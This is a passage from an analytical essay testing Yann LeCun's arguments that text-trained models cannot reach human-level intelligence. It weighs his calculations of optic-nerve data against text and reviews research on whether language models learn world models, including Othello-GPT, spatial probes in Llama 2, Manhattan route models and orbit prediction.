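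One weakness of the comparison is that people also learn from using their notebooks. An engineer who looks up the same command every day soon remembers it, but a language model with frozen weights will always need the note. People also decide for themselves what to write down. In the Bun port, Claude wrote the files, but Sumner planned most of them and noticed when a new rule was needed.

LeCun's 2022 architecture has its own memory module, which the world model reads and writes, and he suggests building it as a table of keys and values. He therefore has little basis for rejecting a store just because it is separate from the network that makes predictions. He could make a stronger argument from speed of learning, the standard he proposed with Goldfeder and others. An agent's notes can meet that standard if they make it faster at the next task. To test this, researchers could give two copies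 of an agent the same long series of related jobs, erase one copy's notes after each job, and compare how quickly the two improve. If the copy that kept its notes soon stopped improving while people doing the same jobs continued to improve, that would support LeCun's premise much better than the fact that the weights are frozen.

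## The amount of data in text and in a child's senses

LeCun's fifth premise is that text carries far less information about the world than the senses do. Much of what a person starting a new job has learned from years of seeing and handling things, for example, never appears in a manual. LeCun supports the premise with the following calculation from *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (2025), where a terabyte (TB) is 10¹² bytes.

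- A language model trains on 3 × 10¹³ tokens. At 3 bytes per token, that is 9 × 10¹³ bytes, or 90 TB.
- By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 5.76 × 10⁷ seconds. The two optic nerves together have about 2 million fibres, each carrying about 1 byte per second. That makes 2 megabytes (MB) per second, and 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes, or 115 TB, in four years.

LeCun concludes that a four-year-old has seen more data than a language model. He adds that a person reading 250 words a minute for 12 hours a day would need 450,000 years to read the text. That number corresponds to 3 × 10¹³ words, but he says the tokens amount to 2 × 10¹³ words, which would take about 300,000 years. The slip doesn't affect the comparison of bytes.

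### How the figures have changed

LeCun used quite different numbers in his lecture of March 2024.

| | March 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of text | 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹³ |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Total text | 20 TB | 90 TB |
| Rate per optic-nerve fibre | 10 bytes per second | 1 byte per second |
| Seen by the age of four | 1,150 TB | 115 TB |
| Sight divided by text | 58 | 1.3 |
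| Waking hours needed to match the text | 280 | 12,500 |

The amount of text grew four and a half times, and LeCun cut his estimate of the data rate of each nerve fibre to a tenth. These changes removed nearly all of the child's lead. In another talk, quoted in Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*, he said the optic nerve carries "about one megabyte per second". That gives 58 TB in four years, less than the roughly 100 TB he gave for text in the same talk, though he rounded both to 10¹⁴ bytes. The Vietnamese site CafeF, in *Lấy ví dụ về một đứa trẻ 4 tuổi*, reports a more cautious version, in which the child and the model have each received about 100 TB.

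His conclusion has hardly changed. At a conference in Paris in July 2026, he argued that children understand the world better from looking at it than the largest chatbot does from reading the whole internet, according to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. The calculation only counts bytes and doesn't measure how much a child or a chatbot learns from them.

### Where the optic-nerve figure comes from

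LeCun's slides give no source for either rate, but both fall within the range that physiologists give. To measure how much a nerve cell transmits, experimenters show an animal's eye the same stimulus many times. They treat the differences between the responses as noise and work out how well the rest of the signal distinguishes one stimulus from another. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts the result at about 2 bits per spike (one electrical pulse). Particularly strong stimuli can drive the cells whose fibres form the optic nerve at an average of 50 spikes per second. At that rate, each fibre can carry at most about 100 bits, or 12 bytes, per second, which is close to LeCun's earlier figure.

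Measured rates are lower. *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* reports a median of 7.5 bits per second per cell in awake mice. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses*, a review, gives averages of 21 and 13 bits per second for two groups of guinea pig cells, and 2 to 3 for rabbit cells responding to flashing spots. *The restless brain* gives a million bits per second for the retina's total output, or about 1 bit per second per fibre. The table converts each rate into a total for 2 million fibres over 16,000 hours.

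| Estimate | Bits per second per fibre | Total by the age of four |
|---|---|---|
| *The restless brain* | 1 | 14 TB |
| Rabbit, flashing spots | 1.8 to 3.0 | 26 to 43 TB |
| Awake mouse | 7.5 | 108 TB |
| LeCun, September 2025 | 8 | 115 TB |
| Guinea pig, slower and faster cells | 13 and 21 | 187 and 302 TB |
| LeCun, March 2024 | 80 | 1,150 TB |
| Zheng and Meister, upper limit | 100 | 1,440 TB |

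The 2025 figure is therefore reasonable, while the 2024 figure was closer to what the nerve could carry under strong stimulation than to what it usually carries. But the 90 TB of text also lies in the middle of this range, so the physiological evidence isn't enough to determine whether the child or the model has received more data.

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun made the stronger claim that about 10¹⁵ bytes had reached the child's visual cortex. According to *The restless brain*, only about 10,000 bits per second reach the layer of the primary visual cortex that receives the signal from the eyes. Over four years that is 72 gigabytes (GB), about 14,000 times less than LeCun said. This estimate may be too low, since the same source's figure for the retina is well below most measurements in animals, but the child's total still gets smaller the further into the brain it is measured.

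### Redundant data

A byte count also includes repetition. When a child stares at a wall for a minute, the optic nerve keeps transmitting, but the last second adds almost no new information. Data are redundant to the extent that one part can be predicted from another, and a compression program shortens a file by leaving out what it can predict.

Text is also redundant. Zheng and Meister cite the classic estimate that English contains only about 1 bit of information per character, because a reader can usually guess the next letter. At five characters per word, LeCun's 2 × 10¹³ words then contain 10¹⁴ bits, or 12.5 TB, about a seventh of the 90 TB. The optic-nerve signal is already partly compressed. The light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, and the retina's circuits reduce this at least tenfold before it enters the nerve. If the signal could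 be compressed another ninefold, the child's 115 TB would hold about as much information as the text.

That seems quite possible. IEEE Spectrum describes a system from Meta that learned from video with up to 95% of each frame hidden. Its developers could hide that much because successive frames are so similar. The figure doesn't apply directly to a child's vision, since a camera's video has not passed through a retina.

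A good reply on LeCun's behalf is that self-supervised learning depends on redundancy. A ball that rolls behind a sofa usually comes out at the other side. This regularity makes the scene compressible, and it is also what a child needs to learn about balls and sofas. Television static has no redundancy, and no one can learn anything from it. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, LeCun similarly says the hope behind self-supervised learning is that a system trained to predict will come to understand the structure of what it sees. *Barlow Twins*, a method he helped develop, applies the neuroscientist Horace Barlow's 1961 hypothesis that the senses recode highly redundant input into statistically independent parts.

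The reply explains why redundant data can be valuable, but it also implies that bytes don't measure that value. A child who sees a ball roll behind a sofa for the thousandth time takes in as many bytes as the first time but learns much less. LeCun's 115 TB includes a great deal of this repetition, along with a great deal of unpredictable detail that his proposed architecture is meant to discard. The part that teaches a child how the world works lies somewhere between these extremes, and the calculation gives no estimate of its size.

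LeCun's own comparison with YouTube raises the same problem for his argument. He notes that people upload about 16,000 hours of video to the site every 30 minutes. One day of uploads would therefore equal the waking experience of 48 four-year-olds. If the amount of sensory data were what mattered, developers could have caught up with the child long ago by training on video. LeCun told Manyika that he had worked on predicting video for at least ten years before prediction succeeded with text, and that learning from video turned out to be much harder. He blames the training method, which, if he is right, means that the amount of data was not the obstacle.

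### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister, two biologists at the California Institute of Technology, give a far lower figure than LeCun's. They estimate that people use about 10 bits of information per second in almost everything they do. An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or 2 words per second. At five characters per word and 1 bit per character, that is 10 bits per second. The rate is similar when people take in information by looking. A champion who solved a Rubik's cube blindfolded had inspected it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or 12 per second. Another champion memorised a shuffled pack of cards at 18 bits per second, and the highest rates in their survey, for reading and for recognising objects, are no more than 50 bits per second.

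At 10 bits per second, a child's 16,000 waking hours come to 72 MB. LeCun's total is 1.6 million times as large.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the lower rate counts only distinctions that change the outcome of a task. It includes which key the typist presses, but not how hard. LeCun's rate includes all the data the eye transmits, such as the grain of the desk beside the keyboard, whether or not the typist uses it.

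Neither of them measures how much a child learns. Zheng and Meister calculate an upper limit, which is that even someone who absorbed 10 bits per second, day and night for 100 years, would acquire less than 4 GB. The limit holds only if learning has to pass through the same narrow channel as conscious perception, and LeCun can object that babies learn by watching, without any task. A chart in his slides shows what babies learn in their first 14 months, including that hidden objects continue to exist and that unsupported objects fall.

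Zheng and Meister anticipate a version of this objection and answer it by citing an experiment on kittens. Researchers raised the kittens among vertical stripes, so that the edges they saw were within about 20 degrees of vertical, and this altered the wiring of their visual cortex. But narrowing the range of angles from 180 degrees to 40 conveys only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. Zheng and Meister argue that the brain learns other statistics of natural scenes from just as little information, because the same statistics hold everywhere in the field of view.

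The example is rather favourable to their case, because a distribution of angles is about the simplest thing one could learn from a scene. Knowing how balls, water and other people behave must take many more bits, though how many more is unknown. Zheng and Meister say that nobody has convincingly proposed how unconscious experience could shape the brain faster than their limit allows, which leaves LeCun's version possible but unsupported.

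### What could be missing from text

The information that data D provide about a fact W has an exact definition:

I(W; D) = H(W) − H(W | D)

H(W) is the uncertainty about W, in bits, before the data D are known, and H(W | D) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be in any of eight boxes, so H(W) is 3 bits. A terabyte of video from the wrong room leaves all 3 bits of uncertainty, while a note with the words "box five" removes them. So to show that text lacks something, LeCun has to name facts that a reader would still be uncertain about after reading it. If he can, the premise holds however much text there is, because no method of processing can extract information that the text doesn't contain.

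In 2024, Fridman raised a related objection with LeCun, suggesting that language is already compressed and may hold enough wisdom to build a model of the world. LeCun answered that language represents what people perceive and imagine only very approximately, and that it has low bandwidth, so "there's just not enough information there". Bandwidth is an amount per second, so it limits what a child can learn from four years of listening, but it hardly limits a model trained on text that would take a person 300,000 years to read.

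The claim that language is only approximate is more promising. LeCun's examples on the Lex Fridman Podcast were imagining how a water bottle looks after a quarter turn, planning something to build out of wood, and grabbing an object. The bottle is a weak example because a description of its shape and some geometry are enough to work out the answer. Grabbing is a better example, because people can write that a wet glass is slippery, but they rarely describe how their fingers adjust as it starts to slide, and most could not if they tried. Any gaps in text are most likely to be in skills of perception and movement.

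A child who has been totally blind from birth receives none of LeCun's 115 TB of visual data but can still grow up to reason, plan and hold a conversation like anyone else. Human-level intelligence therefore doesn't require the data he counts. This doesn't show that text would be enough, because a blind child also hears, touches things and moves around. LeCun could add these senses to his total, and Xataka, a Spanish technology site, describes his comparison as covering touch as well as sight. But his argument would then no longer depend specifically on the optic nerve, and he would need a new estimate for the senses that all children of normal intelligence share.

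Zheng and Meister point out that language can substitute for sight in some tasks. Companies tried for decades to restore vision by sending camera signals to electrodes in the eye, but the patients all remained legally blind. Zheng and Meister prefer a device that recognises the objects and people in a scene and tells the user what and where they are. If this works as well as they expect, a few words can replace a very large amount of image data for many everyday purposes. But the user already knows what a chair or a doorway is, whereas a system that had only ever received the narration would first have to work out what the words refer to.

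### Learning from fewer examples

LeCun's comparison can support a different conclusion, that current models learn much less from each example than people do. By his figures, a child has been awake for 16,000 hours by the age of four. If somebody had talked to the child for all of that time at 160 words per minute, the recommended pace for narrating a presentation, the child would have heard 154 million words. Real children hear far fewer and can still hold a conversation. A model trained on 2 × 10¹³ words has had at least 130,000 times as many as a four-year-old could have heard.

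That ratio overstates the difference in one respect. A model also learns law, chemistry and programming from its 20 trillion words, and no four-year-old knows these. A fair comparison would count only the text a model needs to reach a four-year-old's command of language, which is surely a small part of the whole. But even a 20-year-old who had listened without a break for 16 hours a day would have heard only 1.1 billion words, about 1/18,000 of the model's total.

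The claim that people learn efficiently survives the objections to LeCun's byte count, unlike the claim about missing information. The objections even strengthen it, because the less useful data a child's senses supply, the more impressive it is that the child learned so much. On LeCun's current numbers, a four-year-old and a language model have taken in roughly the same number of bytes, which makes people seem to need nearly as much data as machines. If the child's useful intake is closer to 72 MB, the compressed text is about 170,000 times larger. LeCun therefore weakens his case that people learn efficiently when he argues that their senses supply an enormous amount of data.

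Evolution may account for part of the gap. A child is born with a brain that natural selection has shaped, whereas a network typically starts from random weights. Zheng and Meister calculate that the human genome can hold at most about 0.8 GB, even if every letter of it independently controls the wiring of the brain, which is far too little to store 90 TB of facts. But a short inherited instruction can replace a lot of learning. The retina, for example, repeats about 100 types of cell across the whole field of view, so one genetic change can alter the same circuit in thousands of places. Convolutional networks, which LeCun pioneered, similarly reuse the same weights across an image, so they have far fewer weights to learn.

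The senses may explain another part of the child's advantage. A child who hears "cup" while holding one gets help that a list of sentences doesn't provide, so counting only words may overstate the child's efficiency. The remaining possibility is that the brain has a better learning rule. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could train the same network on the speech one child heard, with and without what the child was looking at. If adding sight greatly reduced the number of words the network needed, that would support LeCun's emphasis on the senses. If it made little difference, the advantage would have to come from inheritance or the learning rule, and more sensory data would not solve the problem.

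Inefficient learning becomes a hard limit only when the data run out. Xataka cites an Epoch AI estimate that the internet holds about 300 trillion tokens of good public text, ten times LeCun's figure for a current model's training data, and that developers could exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. In mathematics and programming, the models' own verified answers can serve as new training data. Most physical skills have no such supply, so a system that needs thousands of times more practice than a person must get that practice in the real world or in a sufficiently realistic simulation.

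## Whether text-trained models contain a model of the world

LeCun's sixth premise is that no amount of text gives a system a world model. Experiments on this seem to contradict one another, partly because researchers use "world model" for different things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists uses that include models of how an environment changes, video generators, and learned simulators.

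One of LeCun's examples helps to separate the meanings that matter here. According to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, he said in 2022 that a driver beside a cliff knows in advance that turning the wheel towards it would send the car over the edge. A system without a world model would have to fall thousands of times to find out. The driver's knowledge has three parts:

- A state representation records how things are now, such as the car's position and its distance from the edge.
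- A predictor takes a state and an action and gives the next state, in this case that a turn to the right ends in a fall.
- A causal theory captures why this happens, so it carries over to new cases such as a bicycle or an icy road.

A "world model" can mean a representation of the world's state, a predictor of future states, or a theory of how the world works. A system can have one of these without the others. A photograph represents a state but predicts nothing, and Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses from cycles in their records without a theory of gravity. LeCun usually means the predictor, but many of the experiments that people cite for or against him test one of the other two.

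### The dictionary and the octopus

Some philosophers and linguists object that a text-trained system's symbols aren't about anything. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every definition leads to more Chinese symbols. A person who already speaks another language might eventually decipher them, but a person with no first language never could. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. He thought some symbols must get their meaning from perception, and that other symbols can then be defined in terms of those. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a description.

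The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published the best-known version of this objection in 2020. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then one day cuts the cable and answers in place of one islander. It handles small talk well. But when a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't give useful advice because it has never seen a stick or a bear.

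One reply is that the octopus had poor data. Millions of people write about the world they observe, so the patterns in their text depend on that world. For example, writers mention neighbouring cities together more often than distant ones, so a reader could in principle work out the shape of a map from text alone. The computer scientist Anders Søgaard argues that if the relations among words resemble the relations among things closely enough, a system can match the two with little or no outside help. In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick found that larger language models could connect words such as "north" to positions in a small grid world and carry this over to new grids.

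Other replies question what meaning requires. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, which text can convey. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen point out that people can refer to things they have never encountered, because their words have a history of use in a community. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still use "elm" to refer to elms, and perhaps a model trained on that community's text can too.

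The argument about reference matters least to LeCun's case, because a model could refer to elms and still be unable to predict what happens when one falls. If a system predicted the world as well as people do, it could reach human-level AI even if its words didn't truly refer to anything. Chatbots now give sensible advice about bears, which shows that the internet contains information the octopus lacked but doesn't settle Harnad's question.

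Bender and Koller also argued that a system trained only on Java code could not learn what the code does when it runs. Developers have since begun training models on the results of running programs, so these models no longer learn about code from text alone. That may be another reason code is an exception to LeCun's objection.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and his colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. They then looked inside the network for a representation of the state of the game, which they knew exactly. Othello is played by two people on an 8 × 8 board. Placing a disc flips any of the opponent's discs that lie in a line between it and another of the player's own, so one move can change many squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models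 of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) describes the version most often studied, which had eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square a player can choose. It was trained on games of random legal moves, without being given the rules or any information about the board.

The network learned to predict legal moves almost without error. To find out how, the researchers trained probes, small classifiers that take the network's internal activations as input. The probes classified each square as empty, black or white, and the best ones were wrong on fewer than 2% of squares.

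A probe can pick up information that the network doesn't use, so the researchers also intervened. They altered the activations until the probe's output for one disc changed colour, then let the network continue. Its predictions changed to moves legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced that board. There is no reason to expect this response from a network that had only memorised sequences of moves.

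Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that the model's representation of the Othello board was simpler than it had first appeared. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, did poorly at classifying pieces as black or white but well at classifying them as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move. A probe's result therefore depends on whether the researcher guesses correctly how the network organises its information. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found that the models learned very similar features of the board.

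Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the claim that predicting tokens can produce only surface statistics. But it can't test LeCun's objection that ordinary text leaves things out, because anyone who knows the rules of Othello can reconstruct every board position from the list of moves.

### Places and dates in Llama 2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama 2, a model trained on ordinary text, news headlines and the names of places, historical figures and works of entertainment. They trained linear probes to predict the location or date of each from the activations at its last token. They scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. Scores were high for places around the world and in the United States, and more complex probes hardly improved them.

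Part of the score comes from spelling. A place name ending in "-ville" is more likely to be in France or the United States than in Japan, and a probe can use this even if the model has no information about the place. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that spelling alone explains half to two-thirds of the raw score for world and US places. If, for example, spelling alone gave an R² of 0.6 and the probe reached 0.9, the probe would have recovered 0.3 of the remaining 0.4, or 75%. The actual share was between 63% and 77%, so most of what remained did reflect information about the places. For New York City, where the 7-billion-parameter model scored only 0.22, the recheck could not distinguish a map of the city from clues in the names.

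These maps came from text, which counts against the view that text can't convey spatial structure. But they are maps of fixed facts, and a model that places Lyon south-east of Paris has not necessarily learned to predict what any action would do.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues objected in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) that correct next moves are weak evidence of a world model. They imagined a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. Because columns are rarely full, a program that picks them at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, yet it contains no information about the board.

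They then trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training text gave an origin, a destination and a series of directions such as "N" or "SW". One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks. Nearly 100% of the turns the models predicted were legal. On new pairs of intersections, the first model found the shortest route 97% of the time.

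A model that had recovered the street map would accept exactly the continuations that the streets allow. If two routes reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination, the model should allow the same turns afterwards. The researchers turned this into a compression score, which is 1 for a model with the true map. They also forced the models off their chosen routes and checked whether the rest of the journey stayed on real streets, as it would with the true map.

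All three models fell well short. When the researchers drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, it contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Adding random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate gave a map much closer to the real one, so occasional errors did not seem to explain the result.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internals of the same models and reached a different conclusion about the one trained on random walks. They could read the current intersection from its activations almost perfectly. When they replaced the representation of one intersection with that of another, the model made the move that would reach the destination from the new intersection in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when they inserted random intersections. For held-out intersections, a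 probe correctly identified where a turn leads 89% of the time. By these tests, the model contained both a state representation and a fairly good predictor.

In the table, "readable intersections" is the share of intersections that Beckmann and colleagues could identify with at least 90% accuracy. The other figures come from Vafa and colleagues. The last two columns show how often a route stayed legal when each step had a 1% or 75% chance of a random detour.

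| Training routes | Compression score | Readable intersections | 1% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 13% | 69% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 0.05 | 17% | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99.6% | 99% | 74% |

Beckmann and colleagues argue that the third model has a good map but fails because it loses track of its position. It represents about 4,500 intersections with 1,600 numbers, so their representations overlap. Far from the destination and late in a long route, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the signal for a wrong one can become stronger. Training routes typically began nine moves from their destination, whereas the median for the routes used to produce the strange map was 32. When the researchers repeatedly reinforced the signal for the correct intersection, success on their detour test rose from 63% to 72%. The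 improvement supports their explanation, but more than a quarter of the routes still failed.

I think both groups are right about what they measured. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model's behaviour was consistent with a map, and Beckmann and colleagues tested whether the network contained one. A passenger cares about the behaviour, but the distinction affects how to fix a model's errors, since a model with a good map needs better position tracking rather than a new map.

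The choice of training routes mattered more than either group's test. Random walks cover the whole network, but shortest routes rarely show what lies off the best path. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern when they applied their tests to Othello: a model trained on random games handled forced moves almost perfectly, but one trained on championship games failed immediately. This is a real concern for models trained on human text, because people mostly write about sensible actions and seldom record what happens after senseless ones.

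### Orbits without gravity

A street map is enough to predict turns, but scientists also want laws that apply to new questions. Kepler could predict a planet's position from the shape of its orbit. Newton explained the orbit by a force, and the same law covers falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer would get from predictions like Kepler's to a law like Newton's.

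They trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted future positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then gave it a little training on a new task, predicting the gravitational force on a planet, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. A model that had learned Newton's law would have produced

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Instead, the search found a different formula for each of five samples, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time. A planet's own mass barely affects its orbit, so the positions don't reveal it, but the researchers compensated for this by supplying two true force values from each test orbit.

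Their more general test trains a model on many small, invented tasks whose answers depend only on the true state, then measures how it generalizes to new cases. To pass, a model must treat two sequences alike when they lead to the same state and distinguish them when they don't. The orbit model failed this test too. In Othello, models tended to confuse different boards that had the same legal moves, as if they had learned only as much of the board as needed to predict the next token.

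The Othello result is weaker evidence against a world model than it first appears. Pretraining on moves raised a transformer's accuracy on a new task, judging whether black or white had more discs, from 75% to 96%. The network had therefore learned a good deal about the board, although it did not extend arbitrary invented rules in the way the test required.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the orbit model's failure to learn Newton's law of gravitation partly to how it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a token. The model started training with no information about which bins were close together, and it never fully learned this. Without reliable distances, it could hardly compute a force that depends on distance.

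Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and varied how many past positions the model could use. For a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (force / mass) × Δt²

A model given only two positions needs something equivalent to the gravitational force to predict well, and a linear probe could read the force from the network with an R² of 0.999. In a model given 100 positions, the R² for force fell to about 0.9, but the dimensions of the elliptical orbit could be read almost perfectly. This second model had learned to predict from the shape of the orbit, as Kepler did, and it was more accurate over long stretches than the first.

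Better prediction and a deeper theory can thus conflict, which is awkward for anyone who expects a theory to emerge from prediction alone, and just as awkward for LeCun, who also wants to train systems by prediction. But Liu and colleagues did not repeat the transfer test. They showed that the network represented a force in a simulation where every star had the same strength of gravity, but they did not show that it could apply Newton's law to something new.

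Vafa and colleagues also ran a small experiment on the large language models o3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions with ten values of the force and had to fill in the rest. The results were mostly poor. The researchers did not tell the models that the values were forces, so the test shows that the models failed to recognise where a law applied, though all three could presumably have stated the law if asked.

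### What competence implies

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, approached the question from the other end by proving that sufficiently broad competence requires a predictor. Suppose an agent can pursue any goal made of up to n steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. Anyone with access to the agent's choices can then calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

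|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 50% and δ is 10%, the estimate is within 24 percentage points for goals of 11 steps, 7.5 points for 101 steps and 2.4 points for 1,001 steps.

The proof works by offering the agent choices between two goals. Suppose a door opens on 70% of pushes. The agent can aim for the door to open at most k times in 100 pushes, or for it to open more than k times. A competent agent will choose "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large, switching at around 70. An observer can therefore infer the probability from the switching point, even if the agent has no separate component that stores it. The theorem doesn't cover agents that care only about the immediate result, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover a world model from those agents' choices.

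The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent sees all of them, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the probabilities never change. The real world doesn't meet any of these conditions exactly. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims a similar result for agents that see only part of their environment.

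The conclusion that a general agent needs a world model agrees with LeCun's position. But the theorem holds for any architecture, so he can't infer that a language model lacks a world model because nobody built one into it. The theorem also doesn't show that language models have one, because it applies only to agents that are competent at the required range of goals. An agent that handles long software projects well would contain a predictor for software, which might be useless for kitchen tasks. And since the theorem assumes that the environment's rules stay fixed, it shows that the agent has a predictor, but not a causal theory that would still hold if those rules changed.

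### The object on the table

In the 2022 interview, LeCun also predicted that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that when someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too. He believed that no text explains this. Critics have quoted the prediction ever since.

The prediction failed about a year later, with GPT-4. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, noted that the model answered such questions easily. GPT-4 could also process images, so it was not a perfect test of text alone. But LeCun's reasoning was weak in any case, because a text can imply a fact without stating it. Stories are full of cups on trays, luggage on carts and passengers on trains, and learning that things usually move with whatever supports them would help a model predict how these stories continue.

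By his March 2024 interview with Fridman, LeCun was making the same general claim with other examples, such as the water bottle. He also argued there that developers can fine-tune a model on common questions, but that many unusual ones will always remain. On this view, a correct answer about the table is weak evidence of a world model, especially since the example is now famous and probably appears in later training data.

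That is a reasonable point about any single question, but making it means giving up the original claim that text lacks the information. It also suggests a better test. An object on a table moves with it only while the table's acceleration is below μg, where μ is the coefficient of static friction between them and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If μ is 0.3, the object slips when the acceleration exceeds about 2.9 metres per second squared. An experimenter could vary the friction, the push and the shape of the object, and check whether a model's predictions change at the right points. A model that passed on unfamiliar combinations would have a usable predictor, at least for situations that someone has already put into words.

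## Training on images, video and robot data

The usual reply to the premises about narrow text and missing grounding is that developers can accept that text is too narrow and still keep the transformer, by also training it on pictures, video, sound and robot movements. Cameras and motors supply the link to the world that Harnad thought symbols needed, while the network stays much the same. If the reply works, LeCun's fifth and sixth premises describe only how developers trained the first language models, and someone can accept both without accepting his conclusion.

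### From pixels to tokens

A transformer processes a sequence of vectors, so it can take in anything that software can turn into vectors. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a family of models that handle text, images, video, sound and movement in one network. To read a picture, an encoder (a smaller network) cuts it into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, converts each patch into a vector and merges every block of four neighbours. A 640 × 480 photograph becomes 300 vectors, each of which takes the place of a token. A second of sound becomes 25 vectors. For generating video, a second encoder also compresses time fourfold, so a second of 640 × 480 video at 24 frames per second becomes about 1,800 vectors.

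Other models turn pictures into discrete tokens. Their encoder keeps a fixed list of, say, 8,000 typical patches and replaces each patch with the number of the closest entry. The picture becomes a sequence of these numbers, which a network can predict one at a time, as it does with text. This loses some detail, because patches that differ only slightly get the same number.

One way to give a language model vision is to attach an image encoder to an already trained model and train the connection on pictures with captions. The model then interprets images with concepts it learned from text. If the encoder was trained to match captions, it may discard details that captions leave out, such as which way a cup's handle points. The alternative, which takes more compute, is to mix text, pictures and video from the start of pretraining, so that the same weights learn from all of them. Cosmos 3 lies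 between the two approaches, because its encoder for understanding images first learned to match pictures with language and was then trained further together with the main network.

Video generators come in two main kinds. An autoregressive generator produces a video one token at a time, the way a language model produces text. A diffusion generator starts with random noise and removes a little of it over many rounds, working on all the frames together. Cosmos 3 combines the two methods, producing words one token at a time and pictures, sound and movements by removing noise. LeCun's objections to token-by-token generation therefore apply only to the part of such a model that produces words, but his objection to predicting pixels still applies.

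### Two futures and a blurred average

Suppose a video shows a ball rolling towards a post, and the ball is equally likely to bounce left or right. One patch on each side will be bright (1) if the ball goes there and dark (0) if it doesn't. A network has to predict the brightness p of the left patch, and training penalises the squared difference between prediction and outcome. The average penalty is

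½(1 − p)² + ½(0 − p)²

Predicting either 1 or 0 gives an average squared error of ½, while predicting ½ gives only ¼, the lowest possible. The same holds for the right patch, so the best prediction is a half-bright ball on both sides, which never happens. The average of the possible outcomes always minimizes the expected squared error, and predicting that average produces the blur that LeCun describes.

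Discrete tokens avoid the blur because the network predicts a probability for each possible token. It gives "ball" and "no ball" 50% each for the left-hand patch, and the program picks one at random. If it picked the right-hand patch independently, a quarter of the videos would show two balls and another quarter none. An autoregressive model makes the second pick depend on the first, so a ball on the left rules out a ball on the right. The dependence on earlier tokens that LeCun blames for compounding errors keeps the picture consistent here.

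Diffusion avoids the blur even though it usually trains with a squared penalty. Let +1 stand for left and −1 for right, and let y be the true value plus random noise with standard deviation σ. The best estimate of the true value is

tanh(y/σ²)

If y is 0.5, the estimate is 0.12 when σ is 2, 0.46 when σ is 1, and 0.96 when σ is 0.5. The network still predicts an average in every round, but only over the futures that fit the partly cleaned picture. As the noise shrinks, one future comes to contribute almost nothing to that average. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026) uses LeCun's V-JEPA 2 to score unfinished videos, and confirms that the early estimates are blurry.

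So the blurred average is a fair criticism of one kind of predictor, but current generators are a different kind. LeCun's complaint about wasted capacity still applies. If the ball covers 10 of 300 patches and carpet covers the other 290, lowering the penalty by one unit on every carpet patch reduces the total penalty as much as lowering it by 29 units on every ball patch. A network of limited size may therefore use most of its capacity to predict carpet.

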